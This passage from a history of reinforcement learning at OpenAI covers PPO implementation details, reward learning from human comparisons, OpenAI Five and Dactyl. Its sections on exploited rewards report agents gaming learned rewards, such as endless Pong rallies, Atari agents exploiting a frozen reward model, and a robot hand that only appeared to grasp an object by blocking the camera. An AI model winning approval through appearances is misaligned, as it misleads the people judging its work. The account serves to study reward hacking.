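PPO1 spread its work over separate processes that exchanged messages. PPO2 ran many copies of a game side by side and passed their observations through the network together, which made better use of a graphics processor. OpenAI reported that PPO2 was about three times faster than PPO1 on Atari. The guide to OpenAI's *Baselines* library later labeled PPO1 an "obsolete version, left here temporarily".

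Four of the PPO paper's five authors, all but Filip Wolski, are also on the guide's author list, and several of them later worked on OpenAI's language models.

### Steps missing from the paper

The PPO code in Baselines differed from the algorithm described in the paper. Heess and colleagues had already noticed in July 2017 that Schulman's public code for the earlier variant normalized inputs and rewards, and added an extra penalty for very large updates. The *PPO2* guide for Stable Baselines, an independent library based on OpenAI's, lists two changes to the algorithm that OpenAI hadn't documented. One clips the value network's predictions in a similar way to the policy. The other rescales the advantages to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that advantages of 100, 200 and 300 have the same effect as 1, 2 and 3.

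"The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization", a post in the ICLR Blog Track, lists what a programmer needs to get right to reproduce PPO2's results across different kinds of task. In Atari games, for example, the code reduces every reward to +1, 0 or −1, so a 10-point target counts as much as a 1,000-point one. The code also makes the agent press the fire button at the start of games that wait for it, though the people asked at OpenAI and DeepMind didn't know where this detail came from.

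Engstrom and colleagues tested how much such details matter. They identified nine in the PPO2 code that the PPO paper omitted or barely mentioned, including reward scaling, a special way of setting the network's initial parameters, and a step size that shrinks during training. They then trained TRPO and PPO with and without these details on three simulated robots, averaging each result over at least 80 agents.

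| Algorithm | Extra steps | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Adding the extra steps improved both algorithms on every robot, usually by more than switching from TRPO to PPO did. With the extra steps, TRPO nearly matched PPO on the hopper and beat it on the humanoid. The comparison slightly favours TRPO and the unclipped version, because the researchers searched for the best combination of extra steps for those two but used the standard combination for PPO. Even so, clipping probably doesn't explain most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

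The last row seems to contradict the original test, in which removing the clip led to a score of −0.39. The difference is probably due to step size. Schulman and colleagues used the same step size for every version, while Engstrom and colleagues tuned it separately for each, and their unclipped policy used steps five to eight times smaller than PPO's. This suggests that clipping partly protects against a badly chosen step size, which helps researchers who can't tune every experiment.

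Different versions of OpenAI's code also gave very different scores. On Breakout, the PPO paper reported 274.8 with the original code, and OpenAI's 2018 benchmark of PPO2 reported 114. The ICLR Blog Track article reported 409 with the final version, from January 2020. It attributes the differences to revisions in the code, though the scores alone don't show which revision was responsible.

The problem continued after Baselines. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested five implementations of PPO, including the one in Baselines, on 56 Atari games. Three beat the human benchmark in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. It therefore matters which PPO code OpenAI's teams used in later work, and some of PPO2's details did reach the program that trained GPT-2 on human preferences.

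### Why PPO became the default

By the time of the release post, PPO had become the default reinforcement learning algorithm at OpenAI. OpenAI attributed this to PPO's ease of use and good performance. Having well-tested code in-house probably also encouraged later teams to choose PPO.

Shared code helps a team test a new kind of reward, such as one learned from people. If the team also writes its own PPO and the agent fails, the fault could be in the reward or the PPO code. With shared code, the team can first check that the agent learns Breakout as well as expected, then change only the reward. It can also compare its results with those of colleagues who use the same code. In the blog post *openai baselines refactored* (2018), a researcher who used the library similarly welcomed it, saying that shared code makes algorithms far easier to compare, extend and check.

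The same post calls Baselines notorious for being difficult to use and extend, although OpenAI substantially reorganized it in 2018. This was probably less of an obstacle inside OpenAI, where users could ask the people who wrote the code. If OpenAI had added the same extra steps to its TRPO code, TRPO might have performed as well as PPO on simulated robots, but it would still have been awkward to use with the shared networks common in Atari agents.

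## Learning rewards from human comparisons in games and simulated robots (2017 to 2018)

PPO can learn from any reward that a program can compute. In June 2017, about five weeks before OpenAI published PPO, six researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to compute a reward from the judgments of people who watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A reward formula for either task would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula can go wrong as the one in CoastRunners did. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but that is hard if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. People can still recognize good behaviour when it is hard to demonstrate or to describe in a formula.

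To use this ability, the researchers collected a few hours of human judgments, trained a reward model on them, and used the model to score the rest of the agent's play. Having a person score everything would have been simpler, but each Atari agent in the paper played for 50 million timesteps, or about 930 hours at 15 timesteps a second. The 5,500 comparisons in a typical Atari run covered at most 0.55% of that play.

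### Earlier work on preferences

Other researchers had been training agents from preferences for years. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, where a designer may know what the swarm should do but not how to reward each robot. The agent demonstrates a behaviour, and an expert ranks it against the best one so far. The agent then updates its model of the expert's preferences and chooses the next behaviour to demonstrate. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small simulated problems, driving a car up a hill and planning a cancer treatment.

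In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, published the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had the expert compare short snippets of behaviour instead of whole attempts. Their program chose situations in which two plausible policies would behave differently. The expert in their experiments was a second program, which was given a good policy and compared each snippet with it.

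Fürnkranz et al. (2012) proposed a formal framework for reinforcement learning from preferences in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. By 2017, there was enough work on these methods for Wirth, Akrour and colleagues to write a 46-page review, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their basic approach was the same as Akrour's and that their way of asking for judgments closely followed Wilson's. Their contribution was to make the approach work on a larger scale. The earlier methods relied on hand-picked features, and the largest of Akrour's continuous problems had four degrees of freedom. The 2017 paper used neural networks to learn Atari games from screen pixels and to control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. It used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments but less than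 ten times as much human time, because the clips were short.

### Three processes running at once

The system consists of three processes:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to get higher scores from the reward model.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the updated model scores the agent's next actions.

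The processes run in parallel, so the agent keeps training while people watch clips. Collecting comparisons during training, called online collection, lets people see new behaviour as the policy changes, so the reward model learns how to score it.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The judge could choose either clip, call it a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discarded the pair. Most of the judges were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Before judging clips from an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

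The researchers found that people gave more consistent answers when comparing clips than when scoring each one. They also tested different clip lengths and found that people spent most of their time on a very short clip working out what was happening, while for longer clips the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to length. They aimed for the shortest clips for which this proportional growth held.

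The researchers also had to hide the real reward from the agent. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen because a network could have learned to read it. In some of Gym's robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which is a hint that falling matters. They removed these endings and replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

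The reward model gives a number to each timestep, but a person only says which of two clips is better. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model's scores add up to R_A over clip A and R_B over clip B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

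If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is e²/(e² + e¹), or 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), which is about 73%. Equal sums give 50%. Chess ratings work the same way, and a player who leads by about 174 Elo points has an expected score of 73%.

People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, split evenly between the two clips. The prediction becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%.

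Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln(0.71), or about 0.35. If the person picks B, it is −ln(0.29), or about 1.23, and training lowers the scores in clip A and raises those in clip B. The allowance for random answers limits the effect of pressing the wrong key. If clip A leads by 10 and the person picks B by mistake, the loss would be about 10 without the allowance, and training would change the model a lot to fit that one answer. The allowance reduces the loss to about 3.

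An Atari clip has 25 timesteps, and one comparison doesn't show which of them made the clip better. But over thousands of comparisons in Pong, for example, people will usually prefer clips in which the ball gets past the opponent, whatever else happens in them. The model can fit these preferences best by giving high scores to the moments around the agent winning a point.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding 5 to the score of every timestep wouldn't change the predictions, so the comparisons can't determine where zero should be. The researchers shifted the scores to an average of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation. This let them train agents with the same settings that worked for ordinary rewards.

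### Choosing which clips to compare

Many pairs of clips would do little to improve the reward model, because it could already predict the person's answer. To find more useful pairs, the researchers trained an *ensemble* of three reward models. Each was trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, with some repeated and others left out. The agent's reward was the average of the three models' scores, each rescaled separately.

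The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. If the models gave clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred in one pair, and 75%, 70% and 65% in another, the program would send the first pair to a person.

The evidence that it helps to choose pairs on which the models disagree is weak. When Christiano and colleagues chose pairs at random instead, performance on some tasks improved. They called their method a crude approximation, since an answer about a pair on which the models disagree won't necessarily help the agent.

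### TRPO and A2C instead of PPO

None of the paper's experiments used PPO. The simulated robots learned with TRPO and the Atari agents with A2C.

In principle, any reinforcement learning algorithm can use a learned reward, but this reward changes during training as new comparisons come in. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because these had already worked with changing rewards in other research. The only usual setting they changed was TRPO's bonus for randomness, because a policy normally becomes less random as it learns. If the reward then changes, the agent may no longer try the actions that have become worthwhile.

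### Results on robots and Atari games

The first experiments used tasks that already had a score. The researchers withheld the score from the agent but could use it to measure how well the agent had learned. They also ran tests with synthetic labels, in which a program compared the clips by their true scores.

With 700 human comparisons, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in all eight simulated robotics tasks. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high score. In the conference version of the paper, they added that the difference might come from the scaling of the rewards or the bonus for randomness.

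Human labels worked better than synthetic ones on one robotics task, making a four-legged robot called Ant walk. People were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Each result from human feedback comes from a single run, and for two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers made the comparisons. The true rewards were also simple formulas based on positions and speeds, so they should be fairly easy for a reward model to learn.

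The seven Atari games were harder. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons usually did about as well as those trained on synthetic labels, or slightly worse. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents came close to the performance of those trained on the game's score in BeamRider and Pong, but synthetic labels never produced matching results in Space Invaders or Breakout.

On Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The researchers thought that short clips of the game might be too confusing to judge. *Learning through human feedback*, a DeepMind post by Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), lists Breakout as another game on which the method "failed to work at all". That is somewhat harsher than the paper's results, which were a score of 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels, but both are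 far below the 303 that A2C scored when Schulman and colleagues trained it on the game's own points.

On the racing game Enduro, the agent did better when trained on human comparisons than on the game's score. The player earns points by overtaking cars, which an agent that acts at random almost never does, so the score gave A2C little to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent a reward for the intermediate steps.

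The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. They saw little point in reducing the number of comparisons much further, because labour already cost about as much as computing.

### The backflip

The researchers also taught agents three behaviours that had no score, making the comparisons themselves. In one, a simulated robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In another, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them after about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background confused it.

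The best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot made of a single leg with a few joints. After about 900 comparisons, it could do a backflip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the comparisons took less than an hour of one person's time, during which the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for a backflip by hand:

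$$\text{reward} = \text{roll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{push} + 0.05\,\text{slide})$$

Here roll is the speed at which the robot rotates backwards, height is how high its body is, and slide is how fast it moves backwards. Push is larger when the robot drives its joints harder in the direction they are already turning. The formula produced a backflip, but OpenAI described it as "a lot less elegant" than the one trained by comparisons. The formula has no term for landing well, which a person comparing two clips would naturally consider.

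The comparison covers only one trick, and the people who judged its elegance had developed the winning method. The hours compared also exclude the time spent building the system, although it can be used for other tricks. The trick is still a good example of a task that is easy to judge but hard to specify.

### Endless rallies and a deceptive grasp

Agents could also exploit the learned reward. In one experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score. It kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements.

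The labels in this experiment were synthetic, so human error wasn't the cause. The clips came from the start of training, when the agent played at random, missing the ball constantly and hardly ever scoring. They therefore probably gave the reward model plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little that scoring is good. An agent can earn a high reward from such a model by rallying endlessly without scoring. Leike, Martic and Legg gave a more general explanation. Once the feedback stops, the agent keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model may score them far too highly.

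Online collection can correct this kind of mistake. When long rallies become common, they appear in the clips people compare. People prefer the clips in which the agent scores, and their choices change the reward model. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

OpenAI's post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked like it was gripping it. The evaluators preferred these clips, and the reward model correctly learned that preference, so more feedback would have made the problem worse. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

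A learned reward can fail because the model predicts people's judgments badly, as in Pong, or because the judgments themselves are wrong, as with the grasping robot. The robot didn't need to intend to deceive anyone, because hiding the object from the camera happened to win comparisons and training made it more common.

### RL-Teacher and PPO

OpenAI combined PPO with human comparisons in RL-Teacher, a free version of the system released on 3 August 2017. It had three parts: a reward model that could plug into any agent, an example agent to learn from it, and a web page on which people compared clips. The agent could use any of three learning algorithms, including the PPO code from Baselines. This must have been the code that OpenAI later renamed PPO1, because PPO2 didn't exist until November. Excluding the agents, the system took fewer than 1,000 lines of code.

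The *rl-teacher* guide takes the user through three stages. The user first trains an agent on the task's ordinary reward to check that the learning algorithm works, then trains one with a reward model and synthetic labels to check the reward model. In the third stage, a person compares clips. In the guide's example, the agent acts at random until the program has enough clips, and training pauses while the person makes 175 comparisons. The reward model trains on these, the agent starts learning, and the program asks for another comparison every few seconds.

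The guide shows several tricks that people taught simulated robots, including a ballet dance and a backflip. Only one, a tap dance by Half-Cheetah, used PPO, and the rest used TRPO. According to the guide, its authors picked the best videos.

RL-Teacher shows that someone at OpenAI had trained a PPO agent on human comparisons two years before the GPT-2 paper did so with text. Switching to PPO was easy because the reward model and the learning algorithm were separate pieces of code. This doesn't show that the later language work grew out of RL-Teacher's code. One trick learned with PPO is also far too little evidence that PPO suited human feedback better than TRPO did.

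### Adding demonstrations

In November 2018, researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI published *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike et al., 2018), which aimed to solve two problems with the earlier method. First, an agent that starts by acting at random may never do anything worth comparing. Second, comparisons convey little information, only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

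The solution was to begin with demonstrations. An expert game tester played between three and nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, and the agent first learned to imitate this play. People or a program then compared clips of the agent, and the agent continued to learn from a reward model trained on these comparisons. In some experiments, the program also paired early clips of the agent with clips of the tester and marked the tester's as better.

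Ibarz and colleagues replaced the policy gradient method with a form of Q-learning that can use demonstrations. The reward model worked about as well as before, further evidence that learning from comparisons didn't depend on any particular algorithm. They also dropped the ensemble, because choosing clips by how much its models disagreed did no better than choosing at random and slowed the system down.

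Demonstrations helped most in games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from comparisons alone. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The agents could also surpass the tester, which is very hard to do by imitation. At Pong, the tester lost by an average of 8 points, while the trained agent won by about 19.

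The next table compares agents that learned from demonstrations and 6,800 synthetic labels with agents that learned from demonstrations and the game's own score.

| Game | Learned reward | Game's own score |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
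| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better on two games and worse on seven, though it used feedback on less than 1% of the agent's play. Part of the gap arises because comparisons show which clip is better, but not by how much. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 both beat a clip worth 10, so both pairs produce the same label. In Seaquest, the player earns far more by collecting divers and surfacing with them than by shooting enemies, but the comparisons didn't convey how much more. Running out of air carried only a small penalty in this version of the game, so the agent stayed underwater and kept shooting.

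Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could be reused. They froze the model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents never did significantly better than agents trained while the reward model was still changing, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, finding behaviour that the frozen model scored more and more highly while their real scores collapsed.

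In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had suggested fixing the reward in advance as one remedy, but in these three games it made exploitation easier. The original agent had also found loopholes, but clips showing its exploits then lost comparisons. With online feedback, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the real score but no lasting exploits.

Most of these experiments used synthetic labels, and labels from real people generally did no better. Human comparisons produced a higher score than synthetic labels only on BeamRider, and clearly lower scores on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. These results weaken the hope, based on Ant and Enduro, that people would often supply a better reward than a game's makers.

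People answered wrongly in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm except on Montezuma's Revenge. A larger problem was that, in trying to help the agent, they judged clips by things other than the game's score. On Montezuma's Revenge, they marked clips down when the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. On Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent then sometimes earned the most learned reward by letting the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

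## OpenAI Five and Dactyl: PPO at large scale (2017 to 2019)

The experiments with human comparisons were small and cheap. Over the same years, OpenAI put far more computing into two projects whose rewards came from formulas written by engineers. OpenAI Five was a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2, and Dactyl was a robot hand that turned a block in its fingers. Both used PPO. Neither involved text or human judgments, so any contribution to OpenAI's language models was indirect. The main contribution was a lesson about scale that only partly applied to language.

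### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains why the game is hard to learn. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the agent acts 7.5 times a second, so an episode has about 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game. At each step the agent receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game and picks one of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, a range similar in size to GPT-2's choice of tokens. The team simplified the game somewhat by limiting OpenAI Five to 17 of the 117 heroes and using hand-written code to buy its items.

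The policy was an LSTM, a neural network that keeps a memory from one step to the next, so it could use information about enemies that had moved out of sight. The final version had about 159 million parameters, and five copies each controlled one hero. The policy and the value network shared most of their layers, which suits PPO much better than TRPO. Early on, the team also considered Q-learning, evolutionary strategies and other policy gradient methods, but it first made progress with PPO.

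OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself. In 80% of games the opponent was the latest version of the policy, and in the other 20% it was an older version, because an agent that plays only its latest version can forget how to beat other strategies. Team members used their knowledge of the game to design the reward, which gave weighted points for events such as winning, collecting gold and destroying buildings, minus the points the other side earned. A system called Rapid ran the games on up to 172,800 CPUs while up to 1,536 GPUs updated the policy.

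Each update used between one and three million timesteps, compared with 64 in the PPO paper's main robotics tests. Larger batches made training faster, though not in proportion to their size. In a smaller experiment, training with a batch eight times as large reached a given level of skill about 2.5 times as fast.

OpenAI Five made little use of PPO's original main attraction, the ability to make several updates from the same data. Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of training, and that using it eight times might prevent the agent from ever playing competently, so they aimed to use each piece about once. Training also slowed significantly when the data came from a policy just eight versions out of date, a delay of only a few minutes. With so many simulated games available, it was better to play new ones than to reuse data from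 old ones.

### From two defeats to the world champions

The training run began on 30 June 2018. In August, OpenAI Five lost two of three private games to Team Secret, a professional team. It then lost both its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. Pain Gaming beat it in 52 minutes, and a team of Chinese veterans beat it in 46.

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, becoming the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. The team then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although that figure counts 3,140 games that human players abandoned.

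OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to longer training. By August the project was already using most of its computing power on this one run, so the only way to use more was to train for longer. The agent had played the equivalent of about 10,000 years of Dota by The International and about 45,000 by the match against OG. The later version beat the August version in 99.9% of games.

A few days after The International, the team also more than tripled the number of parameters in the network, and over the following months it gave the agent new information and new actions. For each change, the team edited the network without losing the agent's existing skill, then continued training. It called this "surgery" and did it more than twenty times.

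By the match against OG, the run had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or roughly 7 × 10²² calculations. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day. The total counts only the updates to the policy, which accounted for about 30% of the cost.

After the match, the team trained a new agent from scratch with the finished code and settings. It used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the computing in the original run, and won over 98% of its games against the agent that had beaten OG. Much of the original computing had therefore gone into finding out how to train the agent. Scale was still necessary, but ten months of corrections to the set-up also helped a great deal.

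### Dactyl and domain randomization

Dactyl had to turn a block to one target orientation after another without dropping it. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used a commercially available robot hand with five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. The reward was the reduction in the angle between the block's orientation and the target, with 5 added for reaching the target and 20 subtracted for dropping the block.

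All the training took place in simulation, but the simulator only roughly matched the real hand. It applied force directly to the joints, whereas the real hand's joints are moved by tendons, and it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. A policy that works in such a simulator will probably fail on the real robot.

The researchers' solution was *domain randomization*, a technique from earlier robotics research. They trained the policy in many inaccurate simulations that differed from each other, rather than in one accurate simulation. If the simulated block always weighs 80 grams, the policy can learn the exact push that turns an 80-gram block, and that push will be wrong if the real block behaves differently. If the weight varies between 40 and 120 grams from one episode to the next, no single push is always right, so the policy has to find movements that work across the whole range or infer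 the weight from the block's first movements. The real hand then only needs to resemble something within the range of simulations.

Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the masses of the objects and the hand's parts by up to 50% either way, and friction by up to 30%. They also varied gravity, added delays and sensor noise, and applied small random forces to the block. They varied the lighting, colours and camera positions for the network that located the block from camera images.

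The LSTM's memory mattered because the properties of each simulation stayed fixed for an episode, so the policy could adjust to them. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, its memory showed whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. On the real hand, the LSTM policy completed a median of 13 rotations before it failed, while policies without memory completed 3 or 3.5.

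Randomization made training much slower. Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of real time) in the plain simulator and about 100 years (50 hours) with everything randomized. But on the real hand, the policy from the plain simulator had a median of 0 rotations. The policy trained with randomization had a median of 13 when motion-capture markers tracked the block and 11.5 with cameras alone. In simulation it usually reached 50, the most the researchers counted.

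Each figure comes from ten trials. The 13 is the median of results that ranged from 1 to 50, but the gap between 13 and 0 is still large enough to be convincing. Collecting much more data would have been hard because the hand kept breaking.

### The Rubik's cube and automatic randomization

Domain randomization requires someone to choose the ranges over which the simulation's parameters vary. OpenAI's engineers had spent months adjusting these ranges, but the results didn't last. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) ran the 2018 policy on the hand again. The hardware had changed since the original tests, and the median number of rotations fell from 13 to 2.

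Their alternative, automatic domain randomization, sets the ranges during training. Gravity, for example, starts at a single value, 9.8 metres per second squared. Every so often, the program sets gravity to the top of its current range, lets the other properties vary as usual, and records how many targets the policy reaches. Once it has enough results, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it raises the top of the range a little, and if the average is below a lower threshold, it lowers the top. It uses the same test to widen or narrow the range at the bottom, and does this for every property. By the end of training on the cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14.

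The simulations therefore get harder only as the policy gets better. Akkaya and colleagues tested the effect of this gradual increase by training other policies on wide ranges from the start. Those policies learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed them further.

The next table shows results for the block on the real hand. Each figure is the median of ten trials, with a maximum of 50.

| Policy | Median rotations |
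|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as first reported | 13 |
| 2018 policy, retested in 2019 | 2 |
| New policy, ranges set by hand, 14 days of training | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, 14 days of training | 11.5 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest run | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies trained for 14 days, because they also had the same network and settings. Automatic randomization clearly helped, but the jump from 11.5 to 42 came from longer training at a larger scale.

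The Rubik's cube was harder. An existing program supplied the moves, and the hand had to carry them out without dropping the cube or jamming its faces. A full solution in the test took 43 steps, with 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. Using a cube with internal sensors that reported the angle of each face, the best policy completed at least half of the steps in six trials out of ten and all of them in two. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway in two trials out of ten and never finished.

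That policy had trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, 130 times as much as Dactyl needed for the block and the same order of magnitude as OpenAI Five's.

Domain randomization is still a standard technique in robotics. *Isaac Gym* (2021) reproduced OpenAI's block experiments in a GPU-based simulator. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) randomizes 16,384 simulated environments on a single GPU, while Dactyl needed 384 machines to generate its experience. *DexMani* (2026) trains a policy to rotate objects with a robot hand in randomized simulations, then runs it on a real robot without further training.

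### One training system for a game and a hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained Dactyl with the PPO code from OpenAI Five "without any modifications", but changed the environment, the reward and the network's inputs. The Rubik's cube project and the hide-and-seek experiments also used Rapid. Rafał Józefowicz, Jakub Pachocki, Jonas Schneider and Szymon Sidor co-wrote both the Dota paper and the first Dactyl paper.

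Both projects also used an LSTM policy and varied their simulations. The Dota team, for example, randomized the heroes' starting strength and the items they bought. Each project trained a single policy for months and found ways to change the network without starting again. In the cube project, the team trained a new network to match the old one's action probabilities and value predictions, then switched to it.

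The same implementation worked on very different problems, which was good evidence that PPO was a general tool and made it a natural choice for OpenAI's next new problem. The code itself does not seem to have been reused for language models. Rapid was an internal system for running huge numbers of simulations, and the 2019 paper on fine-tuning GPT-2 cites PPO2 from Baselines instead.

### What the participants learned

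In June 2018, OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning researchers, including its own, had generally believed that long games would require fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of an agent sets goals for another. OpenAI said its early Dota results suggested that researchers "haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit", provided that the algorithms run at sufficient scale and explore in a reasonable way.

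Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the robotics team, later gave a similar account in a podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?* He remembered some people at OpenAI saying before the Dota project that reinforcement learning might be a dead end. When the project began, people said existing methods would have no chance. He was very surprised that those methods worked extremely well once the team scaled them up. He also said a decent amount of the work was specific to Dota, more than was ideal.

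Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Quartz in 2018 that an AI will learn if it can explore and has enough time. PCGamesInsider.biz quotes him as saying that if you have a simulation of a problem and can run it at large enough scale, "there's no barrier" to what you can do.

OpenAI Five and Dactyl show that PPO can be scaled much further than most people expected before it has to be replaced. Surgery, randomization and fresh data also made a large difference, so the results don't show that scale is enough by itself.

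It is hard to say how much this lesson influenced OpenAI's language models. The Dota team wrote a 2018 paper on choosing batch sizes with Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei. McCandlish and Kaplan went on to lead OpenAI's 2020 study of how language models improve with scale, so the two lines of work had at least some direct contact. But OpenAI had announced GPT-2 two months before the match against OG, and GPT-2 also showed what a larger network and more text could do. Dota probably strengthened a belief in scale that was forming at OpenAI for several reasons.

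### Simulated practice and written rewards

Brockman's claim applies only if you have a simulation. OpenAI Five and Dactyl could generate as much simulated experience as OpenAI was willing to pay for, and a program could score all of it. After the win over OG, Packt Hub quoted the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who pointed out that a bounded game with 45,000 years of self-play is quite different from acting in the world.

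A language model can write as many summaries as anyone wants, but a person has to read and judge each one because no simulator can score them. In the 2017 Atari experiments, people's comparisons covered at most 0.55% of an agent's play. Covering the same share of OpenAI Five's experience would mean reviewing almost 250 years of Dota.

The rewards that OpenAI's engineers wrote weren't perfect either. Someone on the Dota team discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe training missed this improvement because it hardly affected the written reward, so the reward didn't quite match the goal of winning. The team could measure this mismatch because every game of Dota has a winner, whereas a summary has no such final score. In a small experiment, they even trained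 a Dota agent on wins and losses alone. It learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently, though much more slowly than with the full reward.

A reward model makes up for the shortage of human judgments, but it also weakens the case for scaling up training. OpenAI Five could keep improving over ten months of training because its reward closely tracked winning. With a learned reward, more training can make a policy worse, as happened with some Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained against a frozen reward model.

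Pretraining gave language models an advantage that OpenAI Five and Dactyl lacked. OpenAI Five started from random parameters and did not learn from recordings of human games. Zaremba said that when OpenAI began its robotics work, the team thought it could go very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself. He came to believe that pretraining was about a hundred times cheaper as a way to make a model intelligent, and that other techniques could follow it. He said OpenAI had no pretraining data for robots.

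## Why the safety team turned to language models (2017 to 2019)

Alec Radford led much of OpenAI's early work on pretraining while larger teams worked on Dota and Dactyl. During the same period, OpenAI's safety team, led by Dario Amodei, came to think that people would need ordinary language to explain complex goals to machines and check the results. In 2019, members of the team combined the two efforts by training GPT-2 on human comparisons.

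### Radford's language models

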